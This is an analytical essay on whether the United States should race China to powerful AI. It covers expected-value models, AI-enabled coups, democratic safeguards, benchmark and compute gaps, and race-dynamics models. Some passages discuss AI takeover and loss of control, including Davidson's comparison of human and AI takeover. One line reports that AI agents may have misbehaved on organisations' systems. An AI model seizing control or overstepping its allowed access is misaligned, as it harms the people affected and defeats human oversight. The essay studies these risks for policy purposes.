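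People who favour racing can doubt that going slower would reduce the risk of losing control if China led. Amodei warns, in a September 2026 essay quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". If going slower reduces the risk to 5% when the democracies lead but leaves it at 20% when China leads, the value of *v* at which the two strategies are equally good rises from 0.32 to 0.44, so more people should want to race. If going slower did not reduce the risk at all, racing would be better for anyone who preferred a democratic victory.

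The example omits Tegmark's preferred outcome, in which neither country builds AGI. Suppose this outcome is also worth 1, and that if only the United States abstains, China wins unless it loses control of its AGI. With *v* at 0.3 and a 20% risk of losing control, abstaining is better than racing only if China is at least 59% likely to abstain too. With a 90% risk, that threshold falls to 6%. This helps explain why arguments about Chinese intentions matter much more to people who would race than to Tegmark.

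### How bad would an authoritarian victory be?

The value of *v* depends partly on what a country gains by leading in AI. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not shown how a Chinese lead would become domination. One country might have the better model while the other had more robots and factories using AI. To lead to domination, a military advantage would have to be large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures and last longer than the gap between two model releases. Armed drones require minerals, energy, factories and engineers as well as software. If China led in some of these areas but didn't rule anyone new, *v* could be quite high.

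Amodei would answer that sufficiently powerful AI makes up for weaknesses elsewhere, because it can design the drones and run the factories. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that AI will be strong enough to decide the outcome by itself and also reliably obedient. But AI could be both, since a system could be good enough at cyberattacks to win a war without having any aims of its own.

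*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a critique of Amodei's January 2026 essay, argues that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, whereas foreigners should worry about whether it is aggressive abroad. Amodei concedes that the Chinese are the people most likely to suffer from AI-powered repression by their government. Commenters on *The Hopium Wars* argued that the United States has been more willing than China to use force far from its borders.

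That history is relevant, but one of the same commenters asked whether China is more peaceful by inclination or just less powerful. A country that can't win a distant war has a good reason not to start one, and a decisive lead in AI would remove that reason. The same doubt applies to the United States, which would face a weaker rival after winning the race than it ever has before.

*v* could also be below zero, which would make an authoritarian win worse than losing control to AI. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by a person or small group would be worse than one by AI systems. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AI systems only for behaving well, and can watch them much more closely than anyone can watch a growing child. People who seize power also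 tend to be worse than average, and a person may be sadistic or vengeful in ways that an AI with strange aims would not be.

Davidson also gives reasons to think AI takeover could be worse. If an AI system took over, its training would have failed in at least one important respect, so its other values might be bad as well. Future systems may also spend most of their training on tasks such as writing software, with automated rewards for success and little attention to kindness. An AI trained this way might fill the future with things that have almost no value to people. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several researchers had earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

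Davidson's argument supports racing less than it first seems to. The worse an authoritarian victory would be, the more it is worth risking to prevent one, but the argument applies less well to a ruling party that wins an international race than to an individual who overthrows a government, because the party's leaders didn't get their positions by trying to take over the world. An American who used AI to seize power would also be as worrying as a usurper from any other country, so the argument casts doubt on the assumption that a democratic lead is worth 1.

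### Who would control the winner?

Amodei's main fear about dictatorship is that machines will carry out orders people might refuse, and this applies at home as well as abroad. He warns that AI-powered surveillance could work out the most private details of every citizen's life from information already widely available, and that all this could happen quickly or in secret. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he worries that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

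A report announced in *AI-enabled coups* treats the risk of a small group using AI to seize power as comparable in importance to AI takeover, though much more neglected. In both cases, AI systems do work that once required many people, serving either their own aims or those of a small group. The report focuses on seizing power over one country, but its announcement adds that similar dynamics could allow someone to take over the world. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that if an AI system is capable of taking over, anyone who controls it can take over too.

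Solving the control problem would make a coup easier in one respect, because the plotters would need AI that did what they wanted. It would also give enormous power to whoever commanded the winning country's AI. If that country's lead were decisive, no foreign government could restrain those people.

Winning is less valuable if the winner might become a dictatorship, so it justifies less risk. Suppose, in the illustrative example, that if the democracies win and keep control of AI, there is still a 20% chance that a small group seizes power, with a result as bad as an authoritarian victory. The value of *v* at which racing and going slower are equally good then falls from 0.32 to 0.27. If the chance is 50%, it falls to 0.19.

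This assumes that a takeover is equally likely whichever strategy the democracies choose. A race could make one more likely by encouraging secrecy and giving a few people command of the most capable systems. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, lists damage to liberal democracy as one of the three main risks of a race.

The people in command could be company executives rather than government officials. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei names AI companies as a source of danger, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. Angelo's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he said he was deeply uncomfortable with how power in the industry had become concentrated "overnight" and by accident. Amodei compares the danger to the American Gilded Age and the British East India Company, cases in which companies captured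 governments or took on some of their functions. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

Mowshowitz notes that Amodei lists AI companies fourth among the actors who might seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and other autocracies. The order may reflect how likely Amodei thinks each is to try. But a company that trains and runs the most capable models would have access to them before any government did. Mowshowitz also says Amodei is severely limited in what he can say about this in public.

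### Amodei's safeguards

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He treats mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own population as always illegitimate. The Decoder reports that he supports new civil liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent such uses, because AI may create situations that existing law was not written for. He finds autonomous weapons and AI strategic advisers harder to judge, since a democracy might need both to defend itself.

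Amodei's June 2026 essay contains more specific proposals. He wants fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal review panel or the judiciary might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority and respond to it. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including by the police.

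He would also close a gap in American privacy law that lets government agencies buy data people have shared with private companies, such as internet providers, and analyse it in bulk for surveillance or law enforcement. He would give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government a right to advice from an AI at least as capable as the one the government uses in the case.

For companies, he proposes the mandatory testing described earlier and more internal separation of power than private businesses usually have. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He thinks the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

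These proposals address real weaknesses. The domestic weapons ban is perhaps the clearest, because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular use is repressive. The rule about AI advice would give individuals their own tool, so they wouldn't have to rely entirely on officials' good intentions. Without it, a government with powerful AI could bring a case that no ordinary lawyer had time to answer.

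The off switch is harder to rely on. If a weapon responds to a judge only because it was trained to, the safeguard depends on that training working, which assumes that developers have largely solved the control problem. A separate switch does not depend on the weapon's training, but it does require the president and the armed forces to leave the court's access to it alone, which they might refuse to do in a constitutional crisis.

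The safeguards may also come too late. Amodei writes in the same essay that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from an "amusing toy" to a country of geniuses in that time. He presents the safeguards as ideas to consider, so the United States would be trying to pass them while it built the systems they are supposed to restrain. A lead over China could provide some time for legislation, but it would not give a government that benefited from its own unchecked power any reason to use the time that way.

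The Decoder also objects that Amodei wants to forbid certain tools at home while allowing them against foreign autocracies. In January 2026 Anthropic had a contract with the American defence department worth up to $200 million, and Claude ran on classified networks through partners including the data-analysis company Palantir. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses Palantir to track down migrants. The Decoder says this doesn't break Amodei's rules, but warns that his products could strengthen autocracy at home. The more general worry is that a surveillance system built to watch foreigners can usually watch citizens too, and only the law would stop officials from using it that way.

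Opponents of AI regulation fear that safety rules could concentrate power further. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to obtain rules that would mainly hurt open AI models, which anyone can download and run, and so limit competition. Open models give citizens and small companies some independence from the largest developers, but they would also be available to terrorists and to the authoritarian governments that Amodei wants to keep behind. They are therefore not an easy solution for someone who shares both of Amodei's urgent concerns.

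Mowshowitz considers citizens' loss of leverage over their governments a more basic problem than the abuse of particular tools. Governments need their citizens to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out policies, which gives ordinary people some power even between elections. Amodei similarly writes that democracy depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. Mowshowitz expects people to lose this leverage as AI takes over their work, and he doesn't think redistributing wealth would restore it. Amodei's safeguards wouldn't restore it either. They could prevent a sudden seizure of power and still leave citizens depending on the goodwill of people who no longer needed them.

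### Which countries count as democracies?

The case for a democratic lead depends on institutions that can stop a leader from abusing it. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, measures such institutions with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. According to its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. V-Dem defines a liberal democracy as one with free and fair elections, effective checks on the executive by the legislature and courts, and equal civil liberties under the rule of law.

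The largest decline in US democracy was in checks on the executive. V-Dem's measure of how well Congress constrains the executive fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. Its measures of elections stayed stable, so the United States remains an electoral democracy, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* notes.

These classifications depend on expert judgement, so the exact scores are open to dispute. Even on V-Dem's figures, the United States is much more democratic than China, which is near the bottom of the scale. Voters can still remove an American government, and a commenter on *The Hopium Wars* argued that public opinion would then strongly influence how it used AGI. But elections are years apart, and a government with a decisive lead might need only months to entrench itself. Between elections, protection has to come from Congress and the courts, and V-Dem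 found that protection from Congress had weakened most.

Deciding which countries belong in a coalition of democracies is difficult too. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, with only 7% of the world's people living in liberal democracies. They classify India and Indonesia as autocracies. Seven members of the European Union are becoming less democratic, as is the United Kingdom. A coalition restricted to liberal democracies would have to exclude the United States, which is supposed to lead it. A coalition open to every country with free and fair elections could admit the United States but, on V-Dem's classification, not India.

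Amodei's membership rules avoid some of this difficulty because they concern what a government does with AI rather than how it scores on a general index. He would require members to have safeguards similar to those he proposes for the United States. The United States did not meet that standard when he wrote, since he was still asking it to close the gap that allows bulk analysis of purchased data. He also says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but he doesn't explain who would judge whether the strongest member was following the rules, or what the others could do if it stopped. They could threaten to leave, but if they left, they would lose access to American chips and protection, while the United States would keep its models.

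### What would other countries get?

Amodei promises members of his coalition benefits, but not a vote on whether an American company should train a more dangerous model, although a loss of control would affect them just as badly. Coordinated safety rules would give them some influence, but only if the United States accepted their views when it wrote its own rules.

Countries outside the coalition would have even less say. Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that this would make the coalition worse at managing the risks Amodei describes. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances, and inspectors need to see what is happening wherever the danger is, including in countries that nobody in the coalition trusts. Ryan adds that governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Poorer countries with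 weak health systems and cyber defences are among the most exposed, but in Amodei's essay they appear only as recipients of benefits.

Ryan prefers the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which include rivals as well as allies. The United Nations General Assembly would start work on how to verify limits on frontier AI, and the countries most at risk would play a central part in setting testing standards. A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition would have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

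A body of this kind would include many authoritarian governments, which might use it to protect their own programmes. It would also have to inspect AI development, which is much easier to hide than a reactor. Ryan concedes that verification is difficult. Negotiators spent a decade on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Ryan concludes that work on verification should begin early. That is sensible, but it doesn't help a government that expects powerful AI within a year or two and has to decide what to do before the inspectors are ready.

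People in these countries may also value the possible outcomes differently. Suppose that someone in a country allied with neither side values an American victory at 0.6 and a Chinese one at 0.5, because either would leave their own government with little influence, while a loss of control is still worth 0. With the probabilities from the original example, racing is worth about 0.46 to this person and going slower about 0.53. An American who set *v* at 0.1 would want to race on the same evidence. A race would expose both of them to the extra risk, but only the American could vote for the government that chose to race.

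## How big is the lead, and how much time for safety could it buy?

By most estimates in 2026, the best Chinese AI models are three to eight months behind the best American ones. Amodei assumed a two-year lead in his example of a safety buffer, and Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The United States also has about nine times as much compute as China. The lead in models limits how long democracies could slow down, and the lead in compute affects how quickly China would catch up if they did.

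### How far behind are Chinese models?

Analysts usually measure the gap as the time since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a later test of a newer model. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports similar work by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the shortest estimate, based on the Progress Index that the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October.

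| Source and date | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity only | About 4 |
| UK AISI, in Import AI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
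| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 (93 days) |

CAISI estimates the lead with a statistical method used for school exams, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It gives each model a capability score and each task a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fit the actual results. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability, and a more capable model has a better chance. CAISI then draws one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, and measures the gap between the lines in time.

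In the May evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 1,260. On this scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If GPT-5.5 had a 90% chance of solving a task, DeepSeek's model would have about a 39% chance.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can train on public questions or close copies of them, but not on private ones. Public tests also tend to become too easy. When every model scores above 90%, a large difference in ability may change the score by only a point or two.

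Artificial Analysis had the same problem. In October 2026 it rebuilt its main index so that tests with private questions or hidden answers made up 60% of the total. The gap between the best closed model, which people can use only through its developer's services, and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. Moonshot's model had scored 55 on the older version and ranked fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Artificial Analysis also dropped easy questions and added longer scientific and coding tasks, so it's hard to say how much of the change came from keeping questions or answers secret.

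These results give reason to doubt claims that the gap has closed. For example, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference in model performance, based on Stanford University's AI Index. A percentage like this does not show how long China would need to catch up, which depends on how hard the last 2.7% is to gain.

Even with a good index, a lead in points has to be converted into months. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. It also found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, a rate at which 8 points would take about seven months. Both findings could be right if progress has been unusually fast recently, but someone who knew only the points could easily be wrong by three months.

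The answer also depends on which American model the Chinese one is compared with. Suppose a Chinese model released in July scores 52, and American models scored 50 in January and 54 in March. Measuring from January gives a gap of six months, which is too long because the Chinese model beats the January one. Measuring from March gives four months, which is too short because the Chinese model hasn't matched the March one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends fitting smooth lines to both countries' results, as CAISI does. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also advise against judging models from different years by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time.

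The gap seems to be larger on long, difficult tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in about 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never achieved it. Kimi K3 was still a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, which had come out only a month earlier and reached step 11 of the network attack.

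All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies may have stronger unreleased models, and Anthropic reports that Chinese companies are also starting to keep their best models to themselves, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than the public one. A government deciding how much of the lead to use for safety would probably have to assume a lead of about six months, give or take several months.

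### The lead in compute

The nine-to-one ratio is Parrack's estimate from October 2026. About a year earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had put it at ten to one and growing, by adding up the computing power of each country's chips. Anthropic cites a study that found that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

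Those ratios cover the chips each side can use, wherever they were made. China is much further behind in making its own. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on company plans, that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Nvidia's output is only part of the American total, because Google and Amazon also design chips. If the forecast is right, China's access to computing power over the next two years depends mostly on how many foreign chips it can get.

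In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim, who works on compute at RAND, argues that people pay too much attention to which country has the best model. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones on benchmarks while the United States kept far more chips. A country needs only part of its compute to train one excellent model, and the rest to run millions of copies of it and do the experiments that lead to the next one. China could therefore be close behind in models for years and still be unable to use AI on the same scale as the United States.

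### What widens the lead and what narrows it

Export controls work partly by limiting how many experiments Chinese researchers can run. These researchers can find ways to train models with fewer chips, and the controls give them a strong reason to do so. But finding those ways also takes compute, because they have to try many ideas to discover a few that work. Anthropic argues that a country with more chips therefore also tends to find better methods, and that this will matter more as AI does more of the research. The company also says that executives at leading Chinese developers call the compute shortage a main constraint and blame the controls for it.

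Controls on equipment work more slowly but may matter more. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints tiny circuits using very short wavelengths of light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to work without them, so more of its chips are faulty and the rest perform worse. It predicts that SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. China also struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. In the interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei pointed out that the controls cover repairs as well as new machines, so China's existing equipment should become harder to keep running.

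Nvidia's standard objection to export controls is that every chip it can't sell to China creates a customer for Huawei. Amodei accepts that this may be true over 10 to 15 years, but he told ChinaTalk that the most important years would be 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest. If powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2040, the controls might by then have helped create the competitor they were meant to hold back.

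The export controls have never been complete. Amodei cited an estimate that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced chips in early 2025. Around 10,000 were H100s, then the standard American chip, which must have reached DeepSeek through smugglers or a front company. Others were H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally until the government closed a loophole. The rest were H20s, which were still legal. The H20 is poor for training models but good for running them, and Amodei wanted the government to ban its export because newer models use much more computation while running.

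Chip smuggling has continued on a large scale. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If a million chips cost $50–100 billion, in line with Amodei's estimate, those servers would hold 25,000 to 50,000 chips, which could be roughly as many as DeepSeek was thought to have in total.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. In 2025 Amodei worried less about this than about smuggling, because the United States can cut off access to a foreign data centre at once, whereas a company that has the chips in China can keep training new models. But cutting off access does not affect models that a company has already trained.

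Some signs suggest that the shortage is getting worse. In November 2026 EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's next major model from November into 2027, and could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Slower releases would widen the lead without any extra effort by American developers. These delays are only forecasts, though, and both companies had been catching up quickly until then.

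Distillation also narrows the lead, because a follower that trains on the leader's outputs skips much of the work of discovering what good answers look like. The follower also moves faster when the leader releases a better model. Amodei thinks developers could build a statistical test for copying, because a distilled model often picks up the mannerisms of the original. Some developers also hide the reasoning their models produce before answering, which is especially useful to a copier. These measures don't completely stop a determined company, but distillation takes a good deal of compute, so stricter chip controls would also make it harder.

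Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, could do even more damage. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Parrack therefore calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can copy models, weights or research secrets, and says that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves from a foreign government. A theft could erase the six-month lead in models overnight, but the lead in compute would remain because data centres can't be copied.

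### Why would a bigger lead make anyone more careful?

Opponents of American safety laws argue that China would jump ahead if the United States restrained itself, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that this argument was "absolutely correct". The argument is much weaker in his example of a two-year lead, because the United States could spend six months on safety work and still be ahead.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that every month of lead will matter for safety. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, formalizes this idea in a model where the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

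The model doesn't measure leads in months, but we can add illustrative figures. Suppose that making AI completely safe would take 24 months, that risk falls in proportion to the work done, and that each side thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. A side with a six-month lead could then do a quarter of the work, leaving a 75% chance of disaster. A 12-month lead would lower the chance to 50%, and a 24-month lead would eliminate it. If each side thought losing was only half as bad as a disaster, a 12-month lead would be enough to eliminate the risk. Diplomacy that made losing less frightening could therefore reduce risk as much as another year of lead.

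Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and losing is again as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Cutting safety to 0.4 would raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to about 60%, but only 40% of its wins would be safe. Its overall chance of a safe win would fall from 25% to 24%, so it has no reason to cut.

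Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Its best choice is then a safety level of half its capability. Even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, and weaker teams choose less to make up for their lower capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third and the average chance of disaster is 67%. If both capabilities are public, the average risk is also 67%, but it varies much more, because a leader who is far ahead can be careful, while two teams that know they are almost level take almost no precautions.

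Public information is sometimes less dangerous than private information. If losing is only half as bad as a disaster, the risk in this example is zero when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, 56% when they know only their own, and 42% when they know everyone's. The risk is highest here when each team knows its own weakness but can't see when the gap with its rival is large.

This matters because Epoch AI, CAISI and Artificial Analysis publish regular estimates of how close the race is. According to the model, a well-publicised gap of three months could make both countries more reckless than they would be if they didn't know the gap. But the teams in this model choose their safety levels only once, so they can't reward each other for being careful. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh described earlier, competitors can respond to each other over time, and seeing each other's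 capabilities helps them show restraint. Estimates of the gap are probably more useful to countries trying to keep an agreement than to countries that have none.

### How long would the lead last?

The time a lead can buy depends on how fast each side moves. Let *G* be the lead in months of progress at the leader's full speed. Let *r* be the rival's speed and *f* the leader's speed after slowing down, both relative to the leader's full speed. The gap shrinks by *r* − *f* each month, so the lead lasts *G*/(*r* − *f*) months if the rival is faster than the slowed leader. Otherwise, the lead never runs out.

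If a leader with a six-month lead stops completely, a rival that moves as fast as the leader did will catch up in six months. Parrack estimates that a leading American company could do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. At that ratio, the Chinese company would need about 11 months to catch up.

The leader can also slow down without stopping. The table below shows how long a six-month lead would last, and how much later the leader would reach a given level of AI than at full speed.

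| Leader's speed | Lead lasts, rival at 1 | Delay, rival at 1 | Lead lasts, rival at 1/1.9 | Delay, rival at 1/1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full stop) | 6 months | 6 months | 11 months | 11 months |
| 0.25 | 8 months | 6 months | 22 months | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 6 months | 19 years | 9.5 years |

Against an equally fast rival, the total delay is six months whatever the leader does. Going at half speed spreads the delay over a year without lengthening it, which may be useful if safety researchers need to study new models as they appear. Against a slower rival, slowing down gently is much better than stopping, because at half speed the leader would stay in front for 19 years.

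That last figure is very sensitive to the rival's speed, however. If that speed were 0.6 instead of 0.53, the lead would last five years, and at 0.75 it would last two. A plan to go at half speed for a long time therefore depends on knowing the rival's speed much more accurately than anybody does.

China's record suggests that it has moved at close to the American speed. If Chinese developers had moved at 1/1.9 of that speed since 2023, the gap would have grown by nearly six months every year. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months is too small for such steady growth, and in cybersecurity the gap shrank between 2025 and 2026. Parrack's figure could still be right about the future, since it depends on AI doing more of the research, which would make compute more valuable. But Chinese companies have kept up so far despite having much less compute.

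One explanation is that followers have an easier job. Chinese developers can distil American models, read American research, and avoid ideas that have already failed. If so, they would slow down once they had nothing left to copy. *America First*, an essay on Moonshot's success, argues that measures to pace American AI would probably slow open models elsewhere too. It adds that American companies could give their rivals less to learn from by delaying the release of new capabilities, and that this would slow their internal work much less than their releases.

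Suppose, for example, that a Chinese company could close the first four months of a six-month gap at full speed by copying, and the last two at 1/1.9 of that speed. If American development stopped, China would draw level in nearly eight months, and after that it would have to discover everything for itself. This is more encouraging than six months, but the US would still lose most of its lead at the ordinary rate.

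### Could nine times the compute make up for a short lead?

Parrack thinks the United States can pace its AI development without weakening its position against China too much. He would cap the compute companies use for research but let them keep using AI everywhere else. He assumes pacing would be good for safety and asks how much ground the United States would lose to China.

Parrack thinks pacing might delay a company very little, because accidents also cause delays. By October 2026 OpenAI had lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. It had also notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. A company that went more steadily might progress just as fast overall. This is plausible for one company, but a pause at OpenAI doesn't stop Anthropic or Google. The national lead depends on whichever company is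 in front, so one company's accidents delay the country less than they delay the company. Parrack's other argument about timing, that pacing would give the companies time to protect their models from spies, applies to all of them.

His main argument is about how much a lead in compute speeds up research. The United States has nine times as much compute as China, but he estimates that one leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, 3.5 times the compute gives only about 1.9 times the research speed. On these figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute.

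An American company could therefore match its Chinese rival's research speed with less than a third of its own compute, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company and continue to pull ahead, while going more slowly than it could. Parrack's estimate assumes that both companies have equally good AI to help with research. A leader with better AI would have a further advantage, though that advantage would shrink as the rival caught up.

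Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as many copies. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left (8.5 units to 0.5). It could assign several AI defenders to every AI attacker. The figure of 17 assumes a single American research programme of that size. If four American companies each ran one, the ratio would still be 14.

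Running more copies may not help the United States much if China has a better model, though. Nine times as many copies of Kimi K3 probably wouldn't have managed the most serious break-ins in the browser test, where the best American models succeeded in about half of the tasks. If the United States slowed down enough to fall behind by a similar margin, it might be unable to defend itself against China's AI workers, even though it would have many more of its own.

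Parrack considers three other ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. The 3.5-to-one advantage is between single companies, so four Chinese companies of equal size would together have slightly more compute than the leading American one. The Chinese government could order such a merger more easily than an American president could, but combining rival teams and different kinds of chips would still take time. If the merger succeeded, the rival's speed would be about 1, and an American stop would last six months rather than 11.

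Export controls might also fail while the United States was going slowly. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to the Astral Codex Ten essay, says that essay claims the controls could make the difference between an American advantage of 30 to one and one of 1.7 to one. If the ratio between the leading companies fell to 1.7, the American company would be only about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese one. A six-month lead would then last about eight months if the American company stopped completely. Anyone who wants to pace AI development therefore has a strong reason to support the controls, even if they think the race is a mistake.

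The third danger is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Suppose the government believes it is seven months ahead and uses five of those months for safety work, expecting to have two left. If the true lead was only four months, China is now a month ahead. The estimates from 2026 differ by more than three months, and none of them would include a secret Chinese project. The United States could reduce this risk by slowing down gradually and checking the gap often, so that it could speed up again if it noticed a mistake. With nine times China's compute, it might recover from a small mistake. But if, as Amodei has suggested, whoever leads when AI starts rapidly improving itself stays ahead, there might not be time to recover.

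### If making AI safe takes many years

The calculations so far show how much time the lead could buy but not how much time safety work needs. The AI Futures Project is far more pessimistic than Amodei about how much it needs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them. He writes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is "nowhere near that long", he concludes that the United States probably needs China's cooperation.

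Amodei has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one, and has committed Anthropic to trying 14 days. Lifland's group also modelled the effect of such a wait on two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
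|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. They assume that companies apply the waiting period throughout the rapid phase of progress. For the longer period, they also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Companies would have many opportunities to argue that an improvement was too small to count, so the real delays could well be shorter.

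In the model, pausing pretraining, the long first stage in which an AI learns from vast amounts of data, has a much smaller effect. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if the company's other research continued. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. But a small effect makes sense, because researchers would keep improving their methods during the six weeks and could use those improvements in the delayed run.

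If China lost no time, the longer waiting period's delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up most of a six-month US lead, or all of the lead if it is really three months. The measure that Lifland calls a good first step is therefore close to the most the United States could do alone today and still stay ahead, unless it also slowed China down.

American developers would have more time for safety if China progressed more slowly. Suppose they are 12 months from dangerously powerful AI at full speed, and want to delay it for as long as they can while still getting there first. China has to cover those 12 months of progress plus the American lead. Dividing that total by China's speed, as a fraction of full American speed, gives the number of months available, and subtracting 12 gives the extra time for safety.

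| American lead | Extra time, China's speed 1 | Extra time, China's speed 1/1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 22 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 56 months |

With its present lead, the United States could gain between six months and nearly two years for safety. With the largest lead that Anthropic hopes for and the speed that Parrack's figures imply, it could gain more than four and a half years, which may be long enough to count as "many years". But to gain that much time, it would have to build a lead several times larger than the present one, keep its models from being stolen, and finish barely ahead of China, which would leave it with nothing to bargain with.

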